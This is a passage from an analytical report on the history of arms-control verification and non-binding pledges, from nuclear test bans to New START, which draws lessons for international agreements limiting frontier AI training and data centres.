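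After years of accusations, the experiment let each side operate its equipment on the other's test site and see what the work would reveal. It also gave each side an explosion with an independently measured yield, which it could use to calibrate its seismic estimates. The negotiators then completed detailed verification protocols. In 1990 the American government stopped describing Soviet violations as "likely", and the Senate unanimously consented to the treaty in September. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) credits the experiment's success with bringing about ratification that December.

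Van der Vink and Paine believe that much of the argument about verification was unnecessary, and that officials who wanted to keep testing used technical doubts to delay a complete test ban. CORRTEX suited that purpose because it requires a hole drilled beside the bomb in advance, so it cannot detect secret tests. Van der Vink and Paine were not neutral, since Paine worked for the organization that had arranged the 1986 stations and van der Vink for a seismology consortium that later installed more. But they also quote Frank Gaffney, a former Reagan official whose account is good evidence because he opposed a complete ban himself. Gaffney wrote in 1988 that some people in the government saw the limits of CORRTEX as virtues, because time spent on it made demands for a ban easier to resist.

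The limit required little of either country. President Nixon had proposed 100 kilotons in 1974, but the defence secretary insisted on 150. Van der Vink and Paine think the higher figure was most likely chosen because it would hardly affect the American programme. Both countries also had almost two years to test larger warheads before the limit applied. Between then and ratification, the United States carried out about 220 underground explosions and the Soviet Union about 278. By 1990 each side could check that the other was keeping the agreement.

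### Secrets and unused methods

The trade-off between transparency and security affects scientific exchanges as well as inspections. The American government refused to release the Soviet yield data it had received, reportedly even after the Soviet Union gave permission. Governments face a similar problem when deciding whether to help a rival protect its nuclear weapons against accident or theft. Both countries are safer if the weapons are secure. But a working design might show the rival how the donor's own weapons work, so it is easier to share a general idea, such as requiring a code to arm a weapon. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies when rivals share such technology, co-wrote *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which draws on past cooperation to consider how the United States and China might verify AI commitments.

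American and Chinese weapons laboratories began a technical exchange in 1994, with narrow aims and limited funding, but it ended amid charges of espionage. Exchanges between weapons laboratories always invite that suspicion, because the people who know most about verifying weapons often also know most about building them. The Group of Scientific Experts was less open to suspicion because its members could do most of their work with earthquake records.

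From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency ran the Trilateral Initiative, which developed methods for inspecting material from nuclear weapons. The governments never used these methods, so technical progress evidently did not create a demand for inspections.

### What made the difference

| Exchange | What scientists could examine | Was a negotiation waiting? | Did leaders want a limit? | Result |
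|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 conference | Data from one nuclear test | Yes | Apparently | Agreed basis for talks |
| 1959 meeting | Data from several American tests | Yes | Apparently | No joint conclusions |
| Group of Scientific Experts | Mostly earthquakes | Only at times before the 1990s | Not on both sides until the 1990s | Design for the 1996 treaty's seismic network |
| 1986 stations | The area around a Soviet test site | No | Gorbachev did, Reagan did not | Foreign instruments on Soviet soil |
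| Joint Verification Experiment | One explosion at each site | Yes | Yes, for the 150-kiloton limit | Verification protocols |

A pending negotiation gives scientists' work a purpose, but it can also make the work worse. In 1959 every estimate of magnitude had consequences for the negotiations, and the delegations began by arguing at length about which questions they could discuss. The Soviet scientists wanted to defend the 1958 report, while the Americans wanted to revise it. The Group of Scientific Experts had a clearer task and more time, and for most of its existence no treaty depended on its next result.

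Access to real explosions helped most when the dispute was about a measurement. Scientists needed explosions of known yield to establish how well the rock at Semipalatinsk carried seismic waves. Access would have done less to resolve the inspection dispute of the early 1960s, because the number of inspections a government will tolerate is a political decision.

The exchanges may have followed political change instead of causing it, and the timing in the 1980s supports this. Gorbachev came to power in March 1985 and stopped Soviet tests that August, almost a year before the first American station began work. The James Martin Center calls the Joint Verification Experiment a product of the thaw that followed. In *Arms Control Physics*, von Hippel observes that contacts between American and Soviet physicists began in a less promising period and gained new significance once Gorbachev emerged.

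Scientists had some access to political leaders. The physicist Evgeny Velikhov travelled to Britain with Gorbachev in December 1984 and became a close adviser, according to *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026). Velikhov suggested letting the American seismologists in. Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* that international networks of scientists and physicians influenced Soviet policy, though many observers think their influence was negligible. Participants wrote much of the evidence, and they may remember their own part as important.

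Two comparisons suggest that technical work mattered, but only when combined with political will. In the early 1960s the leaders apparently wanted a complete ban, but their experts could not agree that underground tests were detectable, and the 1963 treaty did not ban them. By the late 1960s the science was much better, but no complete ban followed for decades. Other factors complicate both comparisons. Soviet resistance to inspections was also an obstacle in 1963, and some Americans who doubted the science would probably have opposed a ban anyway. Still, the exchanges seem to have had an effect of their own. The doubts raised in 1959 mattered even to leaders who wanted a treaty, and the negotiators of the 1990s did not have to design a monitoring network from scratch.

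## Political pledges without legal force before AI

The three nuclear powers stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958, soon after their experts had agreed on a design for a monitoring network. The pause lasted almost three years, although no treaty required it and nobody had built the network. Governments later made similar pledges about battlefield nuclear weapons, missile exports, hacking for commercial gain and Iran's uranium. These pledges help to show what legal force adds, because legal obligation cannot explain any change in conduct they produced.

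### The nuclear test moratorium

Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, trace the moratorium to March 1958, when the Soviet Union announced a halt to its nuclear tests. In August, Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. According to *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, the United States hurried through 13 tests in the last seven days of October, and the Soviet Union carried out two more in November. In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, Eisenhower replied that the United States no longer had any obligation under its offer but would hold off testing for the time being. The Soviet Union then stopped testing.

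The American promise soon became weaker. It was originally for one year, and the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Meeting* mentions an extension to the end of 1959. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower then declared the United States "free to resume" testing but promised to announce any resumption in advance. The United States carried out no full-scale tests for the next 20 months, although it had promised only advance notice. The two sides were still negotiating, and both cared how they looked to the rest of the world. Eisenhower had complained to his advisers in 1954 that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers."

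According to Burr and Montford's figures, the three powers carried out 231 atmospheric tests from 1953 to 1958, or about 38 a year. At that rate, they would have carried out about 110 tests during the 34-month moratorium, and about 160 from November 1958 to the end of 1962. But the two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962 alone, so the moratorium may have delayed tests without preventing many. The comparison is rough because the later figure includes underground tests, and the pace might have risen even without the moratorium.

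Nobody had inspection rights during the moratorium. Large explosions in the atmosphere were easy to detect from abroad, but the governments had not settled which small experiments counted as tests. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) describes how this affected Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. In 1959 its designers realized that four types of weapon already in service might produce a nuclear explosion if an accident set off their conventional explosives. Normally they would have investigated with a nuclear test, but instead they proposed experiments with so little uranium or plutonium that almost no nuclear energy would be released.

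Eisenhower approved these experiments as "not a nuclear weapon test". Los Alamos carried out 35 underground from January 1960, and a second laboratory carried out a smaller number in Nevada. The most energetic Los Alamos experiment released as much nuclear energy as four-tenths of a pound of high explosive. The government did not announce the experiments, and few people outside Los Alamos knew about them until Eisenhower's science adviser published a memoir in 1976. Even a well-known opponent of nuclear testing later agreed that they were not bomb tests. Still, American officials had decided for themselves what their pledge covered, and the Soviet government had no way to object. A pause in training frontier models would raise the same problem if it did not set a size below which training runs were exempt.

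The moratorium ended during the crisis over West Berlin. The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing, and did so on 1 September. American intelligence had learned of the announcement beforehand, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, but the White House had time to do little more than draft a reply. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks and atmospheric tests the following spring. It had lost some of its ability to respond because many of the testing experts at Los Alamos had moved to other work within the moratorium's first year. Thorn and Westervelt conclude that a testing halt can get a nuclear power "into serious trouble", though weapons laboratories have an interest in that conclusion.

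The Soviet Union may not have broken its word. It had promised to refrain from testing as long as the Western powers did, and France, which had never joined the moratorium, had been testing since February 1960. The United States had long since declared itself free to test. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* reports nearly three years without a full-scale American, British or Soviet test, which is a long time for such a loose arrangement. But each government could leave at any time, and the first to leave had the advantage of surprise.

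### The withdrawal of battlefield nuclear weapons

In September 1991 the Soviet Union was falling apart, and President George H. W. Bush feared that Moscow would lose control of its tactical nuclear weapons. These short-range battlefield weapons included artillery shells and mines. *Tactical Nuclear Weapons*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), explains that such weapons are easier to steal than long-range missiles because they are portable and sometimes less well guarded.

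On 27 September Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy its ground-launched tactical weapons and remove others from its ships. He said he would go ahead whatever Moscow did, but invited the Soviet Union to take similar steps. Mikhail Gorbachev made similar pledges eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin, as president of Russia, confirmed and extended them in January 1992. The American and Russian pledges became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

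The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* reports that the United States had nearly 5,000 tactical weapons overseas in 1991 and completed its promised withdrawals in 1992, though destroying the weapons took until 2003. It also reports that Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine kept their promise to send the Soviet tactical weapons on their territory to Russia by July 1992. RFE/RL's *How Russia Neutralized Ukraine's Tactical Nuclear Weapons* puts the number from Ukraine alone at 2,800 to 4,200. NTI, an American nuclear security organization, estimates that the two sides withdrew perhaps 17,000 weapons from service in total.

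It is much harder to check what Russia did with its own weapons. Outside estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991 ranged from 12,000 to nearly 21,700 weapons. UNIDIR notes that the two sides never agreed on data and declared only proportions, some of which a Russian general gave in 2007.

| Russian tactical weapons | Pledge in 1991–92 | Russian account in 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Ground forces | Destroy all warheads | Repeated the commitment, with no figure |
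| Aircraft | Destroy half | Cut by 50% |
| Air and missile defence | Destroy half | Cut by 60% |
| Navy | Destroy a third | Cut by 30% on nuclear submarines |

Even if these figures were true, they would be of little use to an inspector, because they are fractions of unknown totals. The general gave no figure for the ground forces, which became the main subject of dispute. In 2005 the State Department complained that Russia had not publicly accounted for its nuclear artillery shells and mines, among other weapons. By 2020 the American government had concluded that Russia no longer felt bound to eliminate all its warheads for the ground forces. One reason for this conclusion was that Russia was equipping those forces with the Iskander, a short-range missile that could carry a nuclear warhead. Russia had insisted in 2018 that the pledges remained relevant and that it had cut its tactical arsenal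 by 75 percent.

American judgements have not been consistent either. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* reports that the State Department later found Russia in compliance, a milder judgement than the 2020 finding. The American government based these judgements mainly on its own intelligence, so outsiders cannot easily tell which was right.

The overall reduction is clearer than Russia's compliance with each promise. In 2026 the American military disclosed its estimate of the Russian arsenal for the first time in more than three decades. The estimate included up to 2,000 tactical warheads, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* also cites an independent estimate of 1,477 and an American government finding that there were no signs yet of a large increase. Even if Russia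 inherited only 12,000 tactical warheads, the lowest estimate, and still has 2,000, that stockpile has shrunk by five-sixths.

The pledges were not the only reason for these cuts. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, had already dissolved, so the United States had much less use for nuclear artillery in Germany. Russia could hardly have afforded to maintain the whole Soviet stockpile. Each president also wanted many of the cuts for his own country's safety, which made the problem less like a prisoner's dilemma. But the public exchange gave each government a reason to act quickly and evidence that the other was acting too. A treaty would have required the two sides to agree on numbers and probably inspections, and the Soviet Union dissolved less than three months after Gorbachev replied.

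The United States and Russia never turned the pledges into firmer commitments. They agreed in 1997 to explore further measures on tactical nuclear weapons, but no measures followed, and Russia later made talks conditional on the removal of American nuclear bombs from Europe.

### The pledge against commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping each promised that his government would not hack to steal intellectual property for companies' commercial advantage, or knowingly help others do so. The promise did not cover ordinary espionage. The United States had long accused China of stealing trade secrets for Chinese companies. If the accusations were true, the pledge required much more of China than of the United States.

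Nine months later, Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that China appeared to be keeping its promise. The best evidence came from FireEye, an American security company that investigates break-ins for its customers. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) examined 72 groups that the company believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. It had identified 262 network break-ins by these groups since early 2013, 182 of them in the United States. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports that the monthly count fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016.

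Most of the evidence suggests that the pledge did not start this decline, which began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. A further drop came just before Xi's visit, and FireEye thought China might have arranged it to avoid bad publicity. Anyone who simply compared 2014 with 2016 would attribute to the pledge a change that was already well under way, much as early studies of Article VIII may have attributed earlier reforms to the IMF's rule. Governments can change their conduct in anticipation of an agreement, but it is hard to believe that Chinese hackers were preparing for this one in mid-2014.

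FireEye gives three other explanations. Xi was bringing military hacking under central control and trying to stop officials from using state resources for private gain. In 2013 the company and others had publicly exposed Chinese hacking units, one of them in considerable technical detail. The United States had also begun to take punitive measures. It charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking in May 2014, and in April 2015 Obama authorized sanctions on foreign hackers. Shortly before Xi arrived in Washington, newspapers reported that the administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies, and Obama publicly warned of measures that would put "significant strains" on the relationship.

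The pledge may have given both governments a way to avoid those sanctions. If so, it was part of a bargain, and its wording mattered less than the threat of sanctions. Downs would call that enforcement. The threat could also explain why the decline did not reverse after the summit, although FireEye's data do not separate the effect of the threat from that of Xi's reforms.

FireEye could observe these changes without entering any Chinese facility because break-ins leave traces on the victims' networks. This makes verification unusually convenient. But the company saw mainly what happened to its customers, and it could not tell from its data whether a group had stopped or had become better at hiding. FireEye described the remaining threat as smaller but "more focused, calculated". Thirteen of the groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe or Japan between September 2015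 and June 2016.

Even a confirmed break-in might not have violated the pledge, which defined the forbidden act by its purpose. FireEye points out that outsiders often cannot judge the purpose without knowing who eventually uses the data. One group, for example, collected files on navigation software from an American technology company that might have interested a commercial rival, the Chinese armed forces or both. FireEye was also unsure how much control the Chinese government had over each group.

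The restraint seems to have been temporary. In December 2018, the US Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers with working with China's Ministry of State Security to steal from technology companies in many countries, and American officials said this violated the 2015 commitment. China denied the charges. By then the United States had placed tariffs on a large share of Chinese goods, so China had less reason to hold back for the sake of good economic relations.

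### The Iran nuclear deal

A political agreement can be as detailed as a treaty. In July 2015, Iran reached a nuclear deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that it was made as a political agreement to avoid a vote in the US Senate. Iran promised for 15 years to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, which is enough for power stations but far below the roughly 90 percent used in weapons. It also promised to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium and to use only about 5,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich it, at its main plant. Before the deal, it had about 10,000 kilograms of enriched uranium and had installed about 19,000 centrifuges. If Iran would otherwise have kept its stockpile, the deal required it to give up about 9,700 kilograms.

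Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could check these numbers. They measured enrichment with instruments inside the plants, put seals on unused centrifuges and monitored the workshops that made new ones. In January 2016 the agency confirmed that Iran had completed the first set of steps, including sending most of its enriched uranium abroad, and the other parties lifted many of their sanctions. Over the next three years the agency regularly reported that Iran was within the main limits. Iran had small lapses. In 2016, for example, it twice went slightly over its allowance of heavy water, a material used in some reactors.

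On this evidence, the deal produced a large safety gain that other states could confirm. But it was not purely informal, because Iran already had to admit inspectors to its declared nuclear sites under a binding agreement linked to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the UN Security Council had endorsed the deal in a resolution. The numerical limits and much of the extra access came from the deal.

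President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran stayed within them for about another year, then exceeded the limits on stockpile size and enrichment level in July 2019. In February 2021 it ended the inspectors' additional access, and that April it began enriching uranium to 60 percent. Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

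The order of events makes it unlikely that weak inspection or Iranian cheating ended the deal. Iran had accepted the limits in return for relief from sanctions, and it abandoned them in stages after losing much of that relief. Because the deal had no legal force, Trump needed no one's permission to leave, but a treaty would probably have had a withdrawal clause. The Senate would not have approved a treaty in 2015, when most of its members opposed the deal, so the realistic alternative was probably no agreement at all.

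### Missile exports and cyber norms

Pledges can also last for decades if governments write them into their own laws. In 1987 seven Western industrial powers created the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal group whose members agree to restrict exports that could help other countries build missiles. Its guidelines are strictest for missiles that can carry a 500-kilogram payload at least 300 kilometres, roughly what delivering an early nuclear weapon would have required. The regime has no treaty, inspectors or penalties. It now has 35 members, and similar groups cover nuclear equipment and the ingredients of chemical weapons.

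Each member applies the guidelines through its own export licences. A company that ships a controlled rocket engine without a licence can therefore be prosecuted at home, even though its government has made only a political promise to other states. Britain's code on recruiting health workers also relied on a domestic penalty.

The regime's effect is hard to measure. In the early 1990s Argentina abandoned the Condor II, a missile it had been developing with Egyptian and Iraqi help and European technology, and the export controls probably made the project harder. But American diplomatic pressure and Argentina's return to civilian rule also played a part. Many members would have refused to sell long-range missiles anyway, so a count of refused licences would exaggerate what the regime achieved.

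The record is worse outside the group. China is not a member, but in November 2000 it pledged not to help any country develop ballistic missiles able to carry nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, the State Department has found that China did not keep this pledge. In 2021 the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese entities for sensitive transfers. These are American accusations, and the published version of the finding gave few details of the transfers.

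The United Nations' norms for conduct in cyberspace are closer to a declaration of principles. In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms. One is that states should not breach their legal obligations by knowingly damaging another country's critical infrastructure with cyberattacks. Under others, states should cooperate, protect human rights and encourage the responsible reporting of software flaws. That December the UN General Assembly called on all its members to be guided by the experts' report.

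That same month, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, but Russia denied responsibility. One attack does not prove that the norms have no effect, especially as Russia and Ukraine were already in conflict. But nobody has a reliable count of the attacks that states would have carried out without the norms, and there is no agreed way to establish who was responsible for those that happened. The experts who drafted the norms said that accusations should be backed by evidence but created no body to examine it. The norms may still help governments explain why they object to an attack, but there is little sign that they have stopped the governments most willing to carry one out.

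### What the effective pledges shared

The pledges with the clearest results named a specific action, such as halting nuclear explosions, bringing particular weapons home, or keeping no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. Observers outside the government could also see at least part of the result. Inspectors weighed Iran's uranium, foreign instruments would have detected a large explosion in the atmosphere, and European countries could watch American weapons leave. The hacking pledge was harder to check because its wording depended on motive, but victims could at least detect break-ins.

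Each government also had a reason outside the text to comply. Iran wanted relief from sanctions, China wanted to avoid them, and both Washington and Moscow feared losing control of Soviet weapons. This is compatible with CNAS's finding, drawn from a much longer history of attempts at arms control, that restraint is most feasible when states know exactly what they may not do, are able to comply, can check on one another, and only a few of them need to take part. CNAS does not list legal form among these conditions, and it notes that states have sometimes restrained themselves through tacit understandings.

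Six well-known cases cannot show how often pledges work, because historians remember dramatic successes and failures better than promises nobody noticed, but they do suggest why some pledges last longer than others. In the moratorium, the hacking pledge and the Iran deal, governments showed less restraint when the outside incentive weakened, and they could quickly resume most of what they had given up. The cuts in battlefield weapons lasted longer partly because both sides destroyed warheads, which take years and a lot of money to replace. A pledge to pause the training of frontier models would be more like the test moratorium, because a government that kept its chips and engineers could start training again the next day.

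## Binding treaties with and without inspection

A treaty makes it harder for a government to abandon a promise openly, but the government may still break it in secret. The Soviet Union did so on a huge scale under the Biological Weapons Convention, which gives nobody the right to inspect. Later treaties on chemical weapons and missiles provided for inspections and led to large reductions that other states could confirm, although some governments broke those treaties too.

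### The Biological Weapons Convention

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, and the United States soon destroyed its stocks. Britain, which had also given up such weapons, proposed a treaty banning them. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, describes how American and Soviet negotiators removed a ban on research and a system of on-site verification from the British draft. States signed the treaty in April 1972, and it entered into force in 1975.

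At the end of 1971, just before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own biological weapons programme. The programme eventually had 40 to 50 facilities for research, development and production, some under civilian ministries. Seven or eight were reserve factories, which together could have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. Times Higher Education's *Will plague and pox be the weapons of choice in future?* puts the workforce at its height at 25,000 to 60,000 people.

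The reasons for the decision are still uncertain because the official documents remain secret. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) relies mostly on scientists who worked in the civilian part of the programme and knew little about decisions at the top. One motive was apparently scientific. Soviet biology had fallen behind, and biologists used the promise of new weapons to win support for genetic engineering.

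American deception may have contributed to the Soviet decision to continue developing biological weapons. In the late 1960s the FBI and the US Army fed false information to Soviet intelligence, and even after Nixon announced the end of the US biological weapons programme, a double agent reported that it was continuing in secret. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports the view that this may have reinforced Soviet suspicions. Leitenberg later interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that the deception did not affect the decision. The treaty gave Soviet officials no right to inspect whether the US programme had ended.

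Western governments learned the scale of the programme from the director of a Soviet research institute, who defected to Britain in October 1989. American and British leaders and diplomats then pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times to shut it down, without success. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, and Russia promised to open its military laboratories to visitors. Negotiations over the visits collapsed in 1996, and three of the laboratories were still closed to visitors when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

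Foreigners did get into many of the civilian institutes, but through technical cooperation rather than the treaty. The access came through American and European programmes that paid to convert the institutes to peaceful work.

CNAS counts the ban on biological weapons among the most successful arms control agreements, even though some states violated it. Few states are known to have built such weapons since 1972, but it is hard to tell how many the treaty stopped. The United States and Britain had disarmed before the treaty existed, so their compliance was not an effect of it, and the one large programme it should have ended grew.

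### Why the verification protocol failed

In 1995 the treaty's members began negotiating a protocol, an additional agreement that would have required them to declare certain facilities and accept visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, explained why in the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001).

The main difficulty was the number of places to check. Almost any sizeable biological laboratory or plant could be converted to weapons work, and the American government estimated that the United States alone had thousands or tens of thousands of relevant facilities. The draft would have covered only some of them, and visitors would have seen only a sample of those.

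This might do little to deter a cheater. In an invented example, a country has 10,000 relevant facilities, declares 500 and receives 25 visits a year, so an average facility has a 0.25 percent chance of a visit. Even if every visit to a guilty site exposed the cheating, under the simple detection condition used earlier for a secret AI project, with the same payoffs, the visits would deter only a government that valued next year's gains at at least 99.75 percent of this year's. A careful cheater would use an undeclared site, where the chance of a routine visit is zero.

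Mahley argued that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not have produced complete or accurate information. They could also have exposed companies' trade secrets and American work on defences against biological attack. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, inspections would have revealed too much other information without revealing enough about weapons.

Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, believes that the talks would have failed even without the American decision. Russia wanted to set quantities of dangerous microbes below which a facility would count as innocent. It also opposed investigations of suspicious disease outbreaks, such as the 1979 outbreak caused by anthrax escaping from a secret Soviet plant at Sverdlovsk. Some developing countries wanted rich countries to give up export controls on biological equipment. Because the talks worked by consensus, each group could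 block an agreement.

Ward is a severe critic of the whole negotiation, and nobody can know whether these governments would have compromised at the end. But the United States made sure they never had to decide. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Weapons Convention*, some delegations wanted to approve the protocol without the United States, but the chairman saw no point in continuing without one of the world's largest biotechnology industries. Later that year, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate.

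The protocol might have had some value even if it could not verify compliance with the treaty. The Clinton administration had shared the doubts about verification but thought more openness would help deter violations. A right to investigate a specific suspicion, such as an unexplained outbreak, would probably have been more useful than routine visits to a few declared laboratories.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

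Chemical weapons are easier to inspect for. Mahley pointed out that a limited number of plants make their main ingredients, and these plants need recognizable equipment because the ingredients are toxic and corrosive. If inspectors find such a plant and its government has not declared it, the omission is suspicious.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, takes advantage of this. Members must declare their chemical weapons and the factories that made them, destroy both, and open certain civilian plants to regular inspection. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague sends the inspectors. Any of the 193 members can also request a "challenge inspection" of another, which can begin within 12 hours of notification and which the suspected state cannot refuse (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). No member requested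 one in at least the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because an accuser who found nothing would be embarrassed and might face a challenge in return.

Eight states declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023, and inspectors confirmed the work. Some of the destruction would have happened anyway, because in 1985, twelve years before the treaty took effect, Congress had ordered the army to dispose of most of the ageing American stockpile. But without the treaty, rival states would have had much less reason to believe that the weapons were gone.

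Syria showed the limits of declarations. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. The Syrian government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and an international operation removed them by mid-2014, during a civil war. The threat of force clearly did much to bring this about, but the result is still impressive.

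However, the Syrian government had kept some of its chemical weapons or the means to make them. OPCW investigators concluded that its air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on a town in March 2017. In 2021 the treaty's members suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote, which was a small penalty for a government fighting for its survival. After that government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the chemical programme, far more than Syria had declared.

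The inspectors were therefore much better at confirming the destruction of declared weapons than at finding hidden ones. An AI agreement that relied on each government to list its own data centres would have the same weakness, unless outsiders could independently find any it left out.

### The INF Treaty

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A complete ban was easier to check than a numerical limit because seeing a single banned missile after the deadline was enough to show a breach, regardless of how many others there were.

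The two governments first exchanged lists of their missiles and where they kept them. Inspectors checked the lists on site, watched crews burn, crush or blow up the missiles, and later returned to former bases at short notice. Each side also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. By the deadline in 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American.

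Downs and colleagues doubt how much of this the treaty caused, since the Soviet system was collapsing. Their doubt is hard to dismiss for the older missiles. But the Soviet total included 654 SS-20s, modern mobile missiles that could reach all of western Europe. Lack of money might have forced Moscow to retire some of them eventually, but it does not explain why Moscow destroyed them all within three years, in front of American inspectors.

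The right to inspect under the INF Treaty lasted 13 years and ended in 2001. After that, each side relied on its own intelligence. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and American officials later dated the first tests to the late 2000s. Russia said the missile's range was 480 kilometres, just short of the banned range, and accused the United States of placing launchers in Romania that could fire banned missiles. In January 2019 Russia displayed what it said was the missile's launch tube in Moscow. American officials stayed away because a launch tube reveals little about a missile's range.

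The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019, after giving six months' notice. About two weeks later it tested a ground-launched missile that the treaty would have banned. American officials were worried about the alleged Russian breach and also about China, which had never joined and had built many missiles of this kind.

Continued inspections might not have prevented the dispute, because inspectors could visit only sites connected with the old missiles, and Russia could have developed the new one elsewhere. But inspections might have given the two sides a routine way to examine the issue before the accusation became public. By 2019, neither government seemed eager to save the treaty.

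### New START and what monitoring remains

Treaties had also limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons since 1972. The last of them, New START, took effect in 2011. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, it allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 800 launchers (missiles and bombers), of which 700 could be deployed, or ready for use. The limit of 800 included launchers in reserve, which made it harder for either country to expand quickly.

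Satellites can count missile silos, submarines and bombers, but the warheads under a missile's nose cone are much harder to count from space. American and Russian inspectors could therefore choose a missile at short notice and count its warheads, as the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* describes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* reports eighteen inspections a year before the COVID-19 pandemic. The two sides also exchanged data on their forces and notified each other of changes.

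Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine, and stopped sending data. The United States then stopped sending its data too. For its last three years, the treaty was still binding but had hardly any of its original verification.

The State Department found no large-scale Russian activity above the treaty's limits, although it thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. The Federation of American Scientists notes that this judgement came from national means of monitoring, such as satellites and intercepted missile signals. In theory, both sides had more reason to cheat at this stage because they knew when the treaty would end. But both had planned their forces around the limits, and each could still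 have answered a large increase with one of its own.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, ending its binding limits. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the main limits for another year, but the United States did not formally reply. Afterwards, the Russian foreign minister said that Russia would respect the limits only as long as the United States did. According to RFE/RL, an American official said in Washington on 17 February that he knew of no informal agreement to respect them.

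In November 2026, Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, issued a declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) notes that the three countries, with Britain and France, had endorsed the same sentence in 2022, and that no arms negotiations were under way. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply.

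Each country can still watch the other from space, but the treaty's ban on interfering with that monitoring has lapsed. In 2023 Russia said it would continue to give notice of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The Federation of American Scientists describes a proposal for "cooperative technical means", in which states would use government or commercial satellites to check an agreed limit without sending inspectors. States could count launchers and bombers this way more easily than warheads.

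The warhead count matters more now because both countries kept spare warheads and room on their missiles. The Federation estimates that the United States could eventually double the 400 warheads on its land-based missiles. The United States could also load bombers within days or weeks, from a supply of up to 800 weapons. If both countries loaded everything they could, their deployed arsenals would nearly double. In this respect New START was easier to reverse than the INF Treaty, under which both countries destroyed the missiles themselves.

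A treaty with a fixed end date expires whether or not the danger has passed. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed major arms control and environmental treaties and found that none set conditions for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly dealt with states that wanted to leave early. Finke recommends that a limit on the computing power used to train AI run for a fixed initial period, after which a new organization would set the conditions for relaxing the limit.

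Finke also suggests four months' notice for withdrawal, roughly the shortest time it has taken to build a large AI data centre so far. This is meant to let members react before an outsider catches up. But a member planning to leave could also use those months to prepare, so a short notice period makes the treaty easier to join and less reassuring once it is in force.

### Montreal and Kyoto

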